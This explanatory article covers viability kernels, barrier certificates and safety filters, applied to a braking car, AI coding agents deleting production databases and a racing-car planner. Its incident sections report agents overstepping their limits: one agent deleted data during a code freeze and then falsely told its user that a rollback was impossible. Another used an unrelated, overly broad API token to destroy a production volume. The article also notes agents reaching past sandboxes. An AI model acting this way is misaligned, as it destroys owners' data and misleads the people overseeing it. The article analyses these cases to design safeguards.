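# Viability kernels and barrier certificates as limits on irreversible actions by AI systems

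## What viability kernels and barrier certificates are

A viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can still avoid a specified failure forever. A barrier certificate is a function whose values prove that a system avoids failure. Both ideas come from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Engineers have applied barrier functions to cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

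Viability kernels and barrier certificates bear on AI because many AI systems now act on the world. Learned controllers drive vehicles, and software agents (programs in which a language model issues commands to other programs) change files, move money or send messages. Most of these systems' mistakes can be corrected afterwards, but a safeguard that acts only after visible harm is useless against those that cannot. Stopping such an action in time requires determining, from the present state and the proposed action, whether the failure will still be avoidable a moment later. The viability kernel gives the exact answer for any system whose behaviour can be written down. A barrier function is usually the approximation that is practical to compute.

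### The viability kernel

The state of a system is everything about it and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. An action is whatever the controller chooses at a given moment. The dynamics model specifies which states can follow from a given state and action. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, and whoever writes the specification chooses them.

Take a car that drives straight at a wall. Its state is a pair of numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The action is the braking u, in metres per second squared, up to a maximum a; a negative u means pressing the accelerator. With a dot for the rate of change per second, the dynamics model is

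ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u,

and the car has no reverse gear, so v never falls below zero. The failure set is d < 0: the front of the car has gone past the face of the wall. A car that rolls up to the wall and stops exactly there has not failed.

The driver's best chance is to brake fully and keep braking. The car then needs v/a seconds to stop and covers v²/(2a) metres on the way. So it can avoid the wall exactly when

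d ≥ v²/(2a),

and the states that satisfy this inequality form the viability kernel. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that manage 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m.

Aubin (2011) gives a similar, general definition in *Viability and Capturability*. An evolution, meaning the course of a state through time, is viable in a set K if it stays in K from now on. The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which at least one evolution is viable forever. Here K is everything outside the failure set.

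If the car is instead 30 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s, it is undamaged and a passenger might notice nothing wrong. But even with the brakes fully on from this instant, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A monitor that checks for damage would detect none until the crash, when it would be too late to prevent it. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls such a state unviable because it lies outside the failure set but leads into it whatever the controller does. The step that matters most for a safeguard is what the paper calls a critical pair, a state inside the kernel together with an action that takes the system out of it.

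Such an action can look harmless. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the car is inside the kernel with 5 m to spare. If the driver coasts for half a second, the car rolls 10 m, and at 35 m it can no longer stop in time. Coasting was the irreversible action, because even full braking afterward can only make the later crash less severe.

How much room a system needs depends on its whole state, so a rule about distance alone is not enough. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the largest safe set for a model car on a race track, using five state variables instead of two. They found the same pattern, with the safe region shrinking inward from the edges of the track as speed rises.

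The invariance kernel is stricter than the viability kernel. It is the set of states from which every permitted course of action avoids failure forever. For the car as described it is empty, since a driver who may accelerate can hit the wall from any distance. Suppose instead that a device keeps the brakes partly on, so that the permitted braking lies between 2 and 5 m/s². The worst permitted behaviour is then the gentlest braking, and at 20 m/s the invariance kernel begins 100 m from the wall, while the viability kernel still begins at 40 m. The two distances differ because the viability kernel includes any state from which a good enough controller could avoid failure, and an actual controller may not be good enough. Aubin gives a further reason to study invariance kernels, which is that nobody controls some influences on a system, such as a gust of wind, and the only safe assumption is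 that any of them may occur.

### The safety value function

Membership in the kernel is a yes or no. A safety value function adds by how much. Let l(x) measure how far a state x is from the failure set, positive outside it and negative inside; for the car, l is simply d. The safety value function is

V(x) = the largest value, over all courses of action, of the smallest l along the way.

V is the closest the system will come to failure if its controller does everything possible to avoid it. For the car, the best course is full braking, and the closest approach is where the car stops, so V = d − v²/(2a). At 60 m and 20 m/s, V is 20 m, so the car stops with 20 m to spare. At 30 m and the same speed, V is −10 m, which means the car needs 10 m more road than it has. Some course of action avoids failure exactly where V is zero or more, so that region is the viability kernel, which Wang and colleagues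 call the maximal safe set.

School physics gives a formula for V in the case of the braking car, but most systems have no such formula. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the kernel by repeatedly removing states with no safe successor. For a continuous system, it has to lay a grid over the state space, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Bhave and Khound (2026) note in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*. Barrier functions were developed largely to avoid this computation.

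### Barrier certificates for a fixed controller

Sometimes the controller is already built, and the only thing left to find out is whether the system under that controller can reach the failure set. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, gave a way to settle this without computing where the system goes. Write the system as ẋ = f(x, w), where w is a disturbance, an influence that the controller does not choose and that can take any value in a known set W. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B of the state with these properties:

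- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start;
- B(x) > 0 at every state in the failure set;
- (∂B/∂x) f(x, w) ≤ 0 at every state and for every disturbance in W.

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. B starts at zero or below and never rises, so it never becomes positive. B is positive in the failure set, so the system never enters that set.

For the car, suppose the fixed controller always brakes hard. The brakes produce a deceleration w that varies unpredictably with the road surface, between 4 and 5 m/s². The car starts at a distance d of at least 60 m from the wall, with a speed v of at most 20 m/s. The function B = v²/8 − d is a barrier certificate. At the start, B is at most 50 − 60 = −10. In the failure set d is negative, so B is positive. The rate of change of B is v − (v/4)w, or v(1 − w/4), which is never positive because w is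 at least 4. This proof covers every allowed starting point and every sequence of road surfaces, which test drives could not do because there are infinitely many cases.

Safety does not require that B never rise anywhere. A driver who coasts from 100 m down to 60 m and then brakes is safe, even though this B rises during the coasting. Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a version that applies the third condition only on the boundary, where B = 0. The coasting driver passes it, because at 20 m/s the boundary lies at 50 m and the driver is braking by then. (Such boundary conditions require a function whose slope is nonzero on the boundary, and this B satisfies that requirement.) The stricter version has the practical advantage that the functions satisfying it form a convex set, which computers can search efficiently. If polynomials describe the system and its sets, a computer can search for a polynomial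 B by writing the required inequalities as sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

Such a search may fail because no certificate exists. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) begins with a system of four states. The system starts in state 1 and moves to state 2, from which it can go to state 3 or to state 4, which is unsafe. A certificate assigns each state a number that never rises when the system moves from one state to the next, and that is higher at state 4 than at state 1. No certificate exists for this system because it can go from 1 through 2 to 4, and the number cannot rise on either step. If the last transition is reversed, so that it leads from 4 to 2, assigning 1 to state 4 and 0 to the other states gives a certificate.

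So in this small system, a certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. Prajna and Rantzer extend the result to continuous systems under some technical conditions, including that the sets are closed and bounded and that some function strictly decreases along every path. Their theorem guarantees that a safe system has some differentiable certificate, but not that the certificate has a particular form. So an engineer who has tried all polynomials up to the fourth degree without finding a certificate has learned little about whether the system is dangerous.

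The four states also show how the two kernels differ. Suppose the arrows at state 2 are options open to a controller, and the system can rest in state 3. The viability kernel then contains states 1, 2 and 3, because the controller can choose the arrow towards 3. The invariance kernel contains only state 3.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier certificate verifies a finished controller. A control barrier function instead identifies which available actions keep the system safe at each moment, which is more useful when the controller is a large neural network or its makers replace it every few months. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system running by itself stays inside a region {h ≥ 0} if and only if h is not falling at any point on the region's boundary. Viability theory extended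 this to systems with a controller, which need only have some available action at each boundary point that keeps h from falling.

The first control versions demanded too much, because they required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the region. Take h = d − v²/(2a) for the car, the clearance that full braking would leave. Its rate of change is

ḣ = ḋ − (v/a)v̇ = −v + (v/a)u = v(u/a − 1).

Requiring this to be non-negative means u ≥ a, so that a car one kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as it can. The modern definition lets h fall, only more and more slowly as it nears zero. A function h with safe set S = {h ≥ 0}, where S contains no failure states, is a control barrier function if at every state in S some permitted action u gives

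ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, and Nagumo's condition returns. Ames and colleagues state the theorem that makes the definition useful: if the slope of h does not vanish on the boundary, any sufficiently smooth controller whose actions always satisfy the inequality keeps the system in S. The theorem is silent about where the controller came from or what it is trying to do.

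For the car take the simplest α, multiplication by a constant, which also goes by the name α. The inequality becomes v(u/a − 1) ≥ −αh, and solving for the braking gives

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 60 m and 20 m/s the clearance h is 20 m. With α = 0.5 per second the required braking is 5 × (1 − 0.5 × 20/20) = 2.5 m/s², half of what the brakes can do. The requirement tightens steadily as the wall comes nearer:

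| Distance d at 20 m/s | Clearance h | Least braking u |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | −2.5 m/s² (mild acceleration is still allowed) |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² (full braking) |

A larger α postpones the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α = 1 the car at 60 m may still coast.

A safety filter applies such a rule to another controller's proposed actions. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that tests the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. One scheme replaces the proposal with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. If a learned driver proposes to coast at 60 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. The other scheme leaves the main controller alone until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands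 full control to the fallback policy. This scheme interferes least often, but Wang and colleagues warn that the system can jerk back and forth at the edge if the main controller keeps pushing towards it.

A filter that acts only at intervals, as a digital controller does, has to check the state that an action will lead to. The car at 45 m is in a safe state, but coasting for half a second would take it out of the safe set. The discrete form of the filter therefore runs each proposed action through the dynamics model and allows it only if the resulting state is still in the safe set. Every course that remains open then avoids failure. The viability kernel of the unfiltered system has become an invariance kernel of the filtered one, and avoiding failure no longer depends on trusting the main controller.

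### Why a missing certificate does not prove danger

The safe set S of a valid control barrier function h lies inside the viability kernel. At any state in S, the inequality supplies an action that keeps h from dropping below zero. The same holds at every later state, so some course of action keeps the system in S forever. Since S contains no failure states, every state in S belongs to the viability kernel. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), a work on keeping fish stocks and similar systems within limits, gives the general result that the kernel is the union of all sets in which a controller can hold the system, so each such set approximates the kernel from below.

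The union in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* includes every such set, while a single barrier function gives only one, which may be small. Suppose a cautious engineer plans for braking at 2.5 m/s² in a car that can brake at 5 m/s², and uses h = d − v²/5. This is a valid control barrier function, since braking at 2.5 m/s² holds it constant. At 20 m/s, its safe set S begins at 80 m, so the function does not certify a car at 60 m, although that car can stop with 20 m to spare. Being outside S therefore does not prove that a state is dangerous. Proving that requires showing that the state lies outside the kernel, which means ruling out every course of action.

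The cautious function describes a backup set, the states from which one fixed backup policy avoids failure. Here the policy is steady braking at 2.5 m/s². A backup set always lies inside the viability kernel, because the kernel includes every state from which at least one policy avoids failure. The backup set also takes much less computation to check. The usual method, described by Bhave and Khound, is to simulate the backup policy forward from the current state and see whether it avoids failure. The Simplex architecture also relies on a backup policy. An unverified controller runs the system until a violation is imminent, and a simpler, verified controller then takes over. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, combines this architecture with barrier certificates.

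A cautious barrier function restricts the system's movement more than an exact one, but it can also let the system recover from disturbances. Ames and colleagues point out that if the barrier inequality also holds in a region around the safe set, a controller that satisfies it will steer the system back after noise has pushed it out. For the cautious function at 60 m and 20 m/s, with α = 0.5, the inequality requires braking at 3.75 m/s², which the brakes can deliver, so the car gradually returns to the set. For the exact function h = d − v²/(2a), the car cannot return. Just outside that function's safe set, the inequality requires more than full braking because the car has left the viability kernel.

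Engineers also train neural networks to serve as barriers. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* covers certificates that bound the probability of failure when they cannot rule failure out.

### Two senses of irreversible

So far, "irreversible action" has meant an action after which failure is unavoidable. In ordinary speech, "irreversible" more often means that nobody can restore the earlier state. An action can be irreversible in either sense without being irreversible in the other.

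The car has no reverse gear, so every move forward is irreversible. Once it has rolled from 100 m to 90 m, no action in the model brings it back to 100 m. At 10 m/s it needs only 10 m to stop, so it can still easily avoid the failure. Similarly, a software agent cannot unsend a correct and harmless e-mail, but nothing bad follows from sending it.

A failure can also be unavoidable but reversible. If the wall is replaced by a foam barrier on a test track, and the specification counts any push into the foam as a failure, a car 30 m away and moving at 20 m/s will certainly fail. Technicians can then tow it back and reshape the foam, restoring every variable that the model tracks to its earlier value. Similarly, if an agent restarts a server under a specification that counts a minute of downtime as failure, the failure is unavoidable once the command is given, but the server soon runs exactly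 as before. In the mathematics of Massiani and colleagues, a system that has left the viability kernel can return to it, but only by passing through the failure set.

Viability theory has a separate tool for the second sense, the capture basin. Aubin defines a target's capture basin as the set of states from which some evolution reaches the target in finite time and stays within the set K until then. If the target is the state before an action, the action is reversible in the second sense when the state it produces lies in the target's capture basin. K can be the whole state space if any route back is acceptable, or only the states outside failure if the route back must itself be safe.

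Under the first reading, a rule against irreversible actions lets the car drive up to the wall and park, but the rule is undefined until someone specifies a failure set. Under the second, the rule would forbid the car to move at all, but it needs no failure set, which makes it attractive where nobody can foresee all the ways things may go wrong.

### What every guarantee assumes

A valid certificate is a proof that depends on its premises, including the choice of failure set. Suppose a child's bicycle lies on the road 25 m in front of the wall. The car, 60 m from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, needs 40 m to stop. The certificate is still correct that the car can stop before the wall, with 20 m to spare. But the bicycle is only 35 m away, so the car can't stop before reaching it. The certificate doesn't cover the bicycle because the specification included only the wall in the failure set.

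The kernel also depends on the dynamics model. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car rolls 10 m before it slows down, and the true kernel at 20 m/s begins at 50 m. A filter whose model omits the delay would accept a car at 45 m, even though it can no longer stop in time. Even switching from continuous to discrete time can change the kernel greatly. Aubin's example is the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth. In continuous time, the interval from 0 to 1 is invariant for every non-negative growth rate r, meaning that a population that starts there stays there. In the discrete-time version, x → rx(1 − x), with r above 4, the viability kernel of the same interval is a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval.

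The remaining premise is the bound on disturbances. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) develops its guarantees first for dynamics that the designer knows exactly. It then turns to models learned from data, whose error must be treated as a disturbance within known limits or as a probability. When the error has known limits, the right notion is the robust viability kernel. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines this kernel as the set of starting states for which a single strategy satisfies the constraints in every scenario the analyst includes, and studies how the set changes with the choice of scenarios.

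The car example shows why that choice matters. If the road allows at least 4 m/s² of braking, the robust kernel at 20 m/s begins at 50 m, so a car at 60 m is inside it. If a wet road allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop, and from 60 m it hits the wall at 10 m/s even though it was certified as safe. The designer can widen the bound to include wet roads and then snow, but the kernel shrinks each time. If the bound includes black ice, with no braking at all, the kernel contains only stationary cars.

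## A deleted production database as a viability problem

The car's viability kernel came from a formula for stopping distance. Software agents have no such formula, but parts of their work can be modeled with a handful of states, and a simple procedure then finds the kernel exactly. Database deletion is a good test case. Engineers routinely delete databases, and whether a deletion does lasting harm depends on which backups exist, how long they last and who can restore them. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents mistakenly deleted production databases (which hold a business's live data), and both times the owner at first had wrong information about whether the data could be recovered.

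### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app on it for nine days when the agent deleted his production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion came during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system is supposed to change. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing technical enforced them, because Replit then used a single database for development work and live data, although Lemkin had assumed there were two.

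Replit had a rollback function, but the agent told Lemkin that it would not work here and that the agent had "destroyed all database versions". This was false. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack (2025), described a rollback that reverses database changes along with everything else. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had little basis for its answer. Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV (2025) reported, pointed out that the tool has backups that users can restore with one click. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

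### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when a login credential did not match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for an API token (a password that lets one program command another) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent used it to delete the volume, which held the production database, with a single command that took nine seconds.

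Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so they protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, and on Saturday morning renters arrived at counters where the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

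More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether a deeper recovery was possible. Railway's staff had reason to think it was not. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command. When that customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any copy survived, a Railway employee replied that the command performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

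Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure. Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday, and the data was back within 30 minutes of that contact, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib says the disruption lasted 30 hours, the figure in Crane's post, though the missing three months of data came back only after that. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

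The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token amounts to full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, including ones limited to a single project. But he conceded that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

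### A kernel computed by hand

The following model is an illustration and does not describe Replit or Railway. Its numbers are small so that a reader can check every step.

The state has three parts: whether the database is live or lost, the number of hours n until its backup expires, and, if the database is lost, the number of restore hours r completed so far. Here n is a whole number from 0 to 6, where 0 means that there is no backup, and r is 0, 1 or 2. Time moves in one-hour steps. At each step n falls by one until it reaches 0, and nobody makes a new backup.

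While the database is live, the agent can leave it alone or delete it. Deletion takes an hour, so it leads from "live, n" to "lost, n − 1, r = 0". While the database is lost, the agent can restore it or wait. A restore takes three consecutive hours, after which the database is live again. Waiting resets r to 0. The failure set contains every state in which the database is lost and n is 0.

That makes 28 states, 7 live and 21 lost, of which 3 are failures. To find the kernel, start with the 25 others and strike out every state from which no action is sure to stay among the survivors. Then repeat with the shorter list. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, writes one such pass as an operator on a set of states K:

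𝒱(K) = { s in K : s is safe, and some available action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ K }.

Post(s, a) is the set of states that can follow when the controller takes action a in state s. In this model it always has one member. The kernel is the greatest fixed point of 𝒱, the largest set that applying 𝒱 leaves unchanged.

The first pass removes each lost state from which every available action leads to failure in one step. At n = 1 and r = 0, restoring for an hour gives r = 1, but the backup has then expired and the database is still lost. Waiting also leads to failure. The same is true at n = 1 and r = 1, so both states are removed. The state n = 1, r = 2 remains because the third hour of restoring finishes just as the backup expires, and a live database without a backup is not a failure.

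The second pass checks states against the shorter list and removes n = 2, r = 0. The best action from there is to start restoring, which leads to n = 1, r = 1, a state the first pass removed. The third pass removes nothing. For example, restoring from n = 3, r = 0 leads through n = 2, r = 1 and n = 1, r = 2 to a live database, and all of these states are still on the list.

| Lost database, backup expires in | No restore hours done | One hour done | Two hours done |
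|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | leaves in pass 1 | leaves in pass 1 | stays |
| 2 hours | leaves in pass 2 | stays | stays |
| 3 hours or more | stays | stays | stays |

The number of remaining states falls from 25 to 23 to 22, then stays there. All seven live states are in the kernel, since leaving the database alone keeps it live forever. A lost state is in the kernel when n is at least 1 and n + r is at least 3.

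The procedure gives the right answer for two reasons. First, a pass removes a state only if every action from it can lead off the list, so it never removes a state from which some course of action avoids failure permanently. Second, when the list stops changing, every state on it has an action that keeps the system on the list, so the controller can keep it there indefinitely. The procedure must also end, because every pass before the last removes at least one state. Tsiokos gives the number of states as the upper limit on the number of passes.

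Deleting the database at n leads to a lost database with n − 1 hours of backup and no restore hours done. That state is in the kernel only if n − 1 is at least 3, so a safety filter can allow deletion only when n is 4 or more.

At n = 3 the deletion makes failure unavoidable, but the backup still exists for two hours afterwards. Someone who checks the control panel during that time will see a backup listed and may feel reassured. This is the same situation as the undamaged car 30 m from the wall.

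### The power to force a restore

The four-hour threshold holds only if somebody restores the database in time. Suppose the agent deletes the database at n = 6. An hour later the database is lost and the backup has five hours left. The filter can let the agent do other work for two hours, but at n = 3 it must start the restore itself if the agent has not, and keep the agent from interrupting the restore. One idle hour during the restore resets r to zero and leaves too little time to start again.

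Many real safeguards, such as a prompt that asks a person to approve each risky step, can only refuse commands. Refusing every command means waiting, and waiting after the database is lost ends in failure however large n was at the start. A filter that can only veto must therefore forbid deletion at every n. The states and dynamics are the same in both cases, and only the filter's powers differ.

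At PocketOS, only Railway could restore the data. Crane had no access to the disaster backups, and it took him about two days to reach someone who did. Such a delay raises the threshold for safe deletion. If the restore can begin only k hours after the deletion is complete, deletion is safe when n is at least 4 + k. With a delay of 30 hours, the backup must have at least 34 hours left when the deletion starts.

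The agent that did the damage is a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that the confusion that caused the damage will also spoil the agent's attempt to undo it, and that recovery may need systems outside the agent. The Replit agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible fits this argument. A filter that relied on that claim would have wrongly ruled out a restore.

The model also assumes that restores always work. If any restore hour may fail and set r back to zero, Post contains two states for every restore action, and the procedure requires both to stay on the list. The first pass then removes all the lost states with n = 1, the second removes those with n = 2, and after six passes none are left. The filter must now refuse every deletion, because it has to allow for the restore failing again and again, however improbable that is. If the designer assumes at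 most one failed hour, the rule becomes usable again. The worst case is a failure in the third hour, which wastes three hours and leaves three more to go, so the backup needs seven hours left at the moment of deletion. This assumption about failures plays the same role as the bound on road surfaces in the braking car example.

### Where the value of n comes from

The model includes n in the state, but in a real company somebody has to find it out, and it can depend on details unrelated to the data. Until the PocketOS incident, a volume that a Railway customer deleted through the web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. In the model's terms, n was 48 for the dashboard and 0 for the API, which the agent used.

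The retention period that a company advertises may also be the wrong value for n. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, which would give n = 144, but deleting a volume also deletes these backups, so n is 0 when deciding whether to delete the volume. Only the copies at the other site counted toward n, and the documentation on volume backups would not have led a customer to rely on those copies.

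When the true n is uncertain, a filter has to use the smallest value its information allows. If a backup has between 2 and 9 hours left, the filter must assume 2 and refuse the deletion. Underestimating n does little harm. A filter protecting PocketOS, with Railway's public documentation as its model, would have treated the deletion as final and blocked it. It would have been wrong about the disaster backups, but the error would only have stopped a deletion that nobody had asked for.

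The same error is harmful when someone is trying to recover data. SaaStr writes that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery of its data, and Crane's customers worked through a weekend believing that three months of bookings were gone. The employee's answer to the other Railway customer may also have been too pessimistic. The low estimate should therefore be used when deciding whether to delete, but after a deletion it is sensible to assume that a copy might exist and look for it.

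Overestimates defeat the filter, and they can arise without anyone making a mistake at the time. According to Replit's 2025 documentation, a rollback reversed database changes. According to its current documentation, the rollback feature does not automatically restore the production database, and users need a separate procedure. A filter built on the 2025 text would now wrongly classify deletions as reversible by rollback and approve them.

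The failure set needs the same scrutiny. The model treats a database as either live or lost, so it would count PocketOS as recovered on Saturday, when Crane restored a three-month-old copy, even though the rental companies were still missing three months of records. To account for that loss, the state would have to include the age of the backup, and the failure set would have to include a live database missing more than, say, a day of records. Restoring the old copy would then still leave the system in the failure set, so deleting the database would have been forbidden even if Crane could have restored that copy in a minute. A failure set that also included a morning without service would have forbidden the deletion regardless of any backup.

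### Two permitted steps, one forbidden sequence

Suppose the agent has one more action, "delete backup", which takes an hour and sets n to 0. People delete backups for ordinary reasons, such as saving on storage. The kernel stays the same because the new action never helps avoid failure.

With a live database and n = 6, the filter allows the agent to delete the database, since five hours remain for a restore that takes three. It also allows the agent to delete the backup, since a live database without a backup is in the kernel. But it does not allow both. If the agent deletes the backup first, the state becomes "live, n = 0", and deleting the database from there leads to failure. If the agent deletes the database first, it can be restored only from the backup, so the filter must block the backup's deletion.

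Whether either command is irreversible, in the sense of making failure unavoidable, depends on the system's state when the command arrives. This is a problem for any scheme that gives each tool call one fixed label, such as "reversible" or "irreversible". A filter based on the kernel can handle this without storing earlier commands, provided that the state records whether a backup still exists.

It does need to handle one command at a time. If one agent asks to delete the database at the same moment that another asks to delete the backup, two separate checks will both find n = 6 and approve. The two deletions together then cause the failure that each check was supposed to prevent.

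Railway's old command combined both steps. Deleting the volume removed the database and the volume's backups together, even if the customer thought it was only the first step. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now waits 48 hours before making any deletion final, and keeps the backups for that time too. In the model, deletion would then always lead to n = 48, and a filter could allow it from any live state as long as somebody notices in time. That might not happen over a weekend, because a deletion at six on Friday evening becomes final at six on Sunday evening, before most offices open.

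A sequence can also turn harmful because an earlier step failed unnoticed. Vanlightly recounts how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. It moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, and each move destroyed a file. The same commands would have been harmless if the folder had existed. A filter would have caught the first move only if it had checked the disk for the folder instead of relying on the agent's record of its actions.

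### Sandboxes and the invariance kernel

After July 2025, Replit chose a different remedy and removed the action from those available to the agent. Replit's documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database, so it experiments on a separate development database and reads live data from a read-only copy. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

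This is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, and the invariance kernel describes what the sandbox has to achieve. The same procedure computes that kernel, except that a state now stays on the list only if *every* available action, rather than at least one, leads to a state on the list.

When the backup model includes both delete actions, its invariance kernel is empty, so an agent free to do anything can cause failure from any state. The first pass removes every lost state, because the agent could delete the backup. It also removes the live states with n = 0 and n = 1, where deleting the database causes immediate failure. The second pass removes the remaining live states, because deleting the database leads from each of them to a lost state that the first pass removed.

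If the action "delete database" is removed, every live state leads only to live states, and the invariance kernel consists of all seven live states. The agent can keep the action "delete backup", which does no harm in this model as long as the database stays live. Removing "delete backup" instead would not help, because the agent could still delete the database and wait for the backup to expire.

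A sandbox therefore works whatever the agent does, even if it deliberately tries to cause damage, and nobody has to know n or stand ready to restore the database. A filter needs only one safe course of action from each state, plus the power to impose it, so it permits more. In this model it can operate in 22 states, compared with 7 for the sandbox, and it lets the agent delete a database that is really no longer wanted. A company that cannot guarantee a restore within the time available should choose the sandbox.

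Telling an agent not to do something is neither of these. Neither Lemkin's eleven warnings nor the rule against destructive commands in the PocketOS agent's instructions removed an action. Crane likewise writes that system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing". When an invariance kernel is calculated, an action counts as available if the agent can take it, whatever its instructions are.

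This is also why a sandbox's guarantee depends on a complete list of the actions available to the agent. Railway offers agents a dedicated connection with a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The claim can hold only for commands that pass through that connection. The agent at PocketOS used a token from a file on disk to reach an older access route that the designers of the safer routes had left open. In 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their sandboxes, so containment is also an assumption of the model. If a single overlooked token makes "delete database" available to the agent again, the invariance kernel shrinks from seven states to none.

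## A racing car that steers by a precomputed viability kernel

The database model had 28 states, few enough to check by hand. A moving car has infinitely many states, so a computer has to replace them with a finite grid before it can run the same procedure. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) did this for miniature race cars at ETH Zurich.

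The cars are 1:43 scale models, about 10 cm long and 5 cm wide, and the track is 37 cm wide. An infrared camera system measures the car's position, heading and velocity, and a computer beside the track sends steering and motor commands over Bluetooth. The aim is to drive laps as fast as possible, and the failure set is everything off the track.

### The state and the grid

A realistic model of the car has six state variables: two for position, one for heading, and three for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Liniger and Lygeros plan with a four-variable model that divides a drive into 0.16-second segments. In each segment, the car holds one of 129 steady motions, or modes, such as going straight at 2 m/s. Some of the modes are drifts. The state is (X, Y, φ, q), where X and Y give the position, φ the heading and q the current mode. The action is the choice of the next mode, and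 a switch is allowed only if the six-variable model can make the change in about half a segment.

The car that drove at a wall always had the option of stopping, but none of this car's modes is standing still, so a state is viable only if the car can keep driving on the track forever.

The coarser of the two main grids has points spaced 4 cm apart in position and 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) apart in heading. It has 65,528,130 points (3,215 positions × 158 headings × 129 modes). The finer grid, with 3 cm spacing, has 157,284,540 points. The elimination procedure from the database model leaves about 35% of the points. Before the car moved, the procedure ran for 5 hours on the coarse grid and 12 hours on the fine one.

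### Pruning paths while the car drives

The planner plans a path over the next three segments, or 0.48 seconds. Without a kernel, it builds every permitted chain of three modes, discards those that leave the track and picks the one that ends farthest along the centre line. A second controller, using the six-variable model, then computes the steering and motor commands that make the car follow this path.

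This has two weaknesses. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of segments, and a path can stay on the track for 0.48 seconds yet end at a speed too high for the next bend. This danger increases when the planner always picks the path with the most progress.

A lookup table lists, for each grid point in the viability kernel, the modes that lead to another point in the kernel, and the planner uses only those modes to extend its chains. Rejecting one mode in the first segment also eliminates every chain that would have continued from it. Choosing a mode that takes the car out of the kernel would be an irreversible action, and the planner never considers such modes.

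In simulation, the coarse kernel cut the median planning time from 43.7 to 0.9 milliseconds and the longest from 334 to 8. The car needs new commands every 20 milliseconds, so only the planner with a kernel was fast enough for a real car. The car also drove faster with the kernel, averaging 8.57 seconds per lap instead of 8.77. Planning time still grows exponentially with the number of segments planned. Adding a fourth segment raised the median to 17 milliseconds and the longest to 114, and saved only a hundredth of a second per lap.

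### How rounding makes an unsafe state look safe

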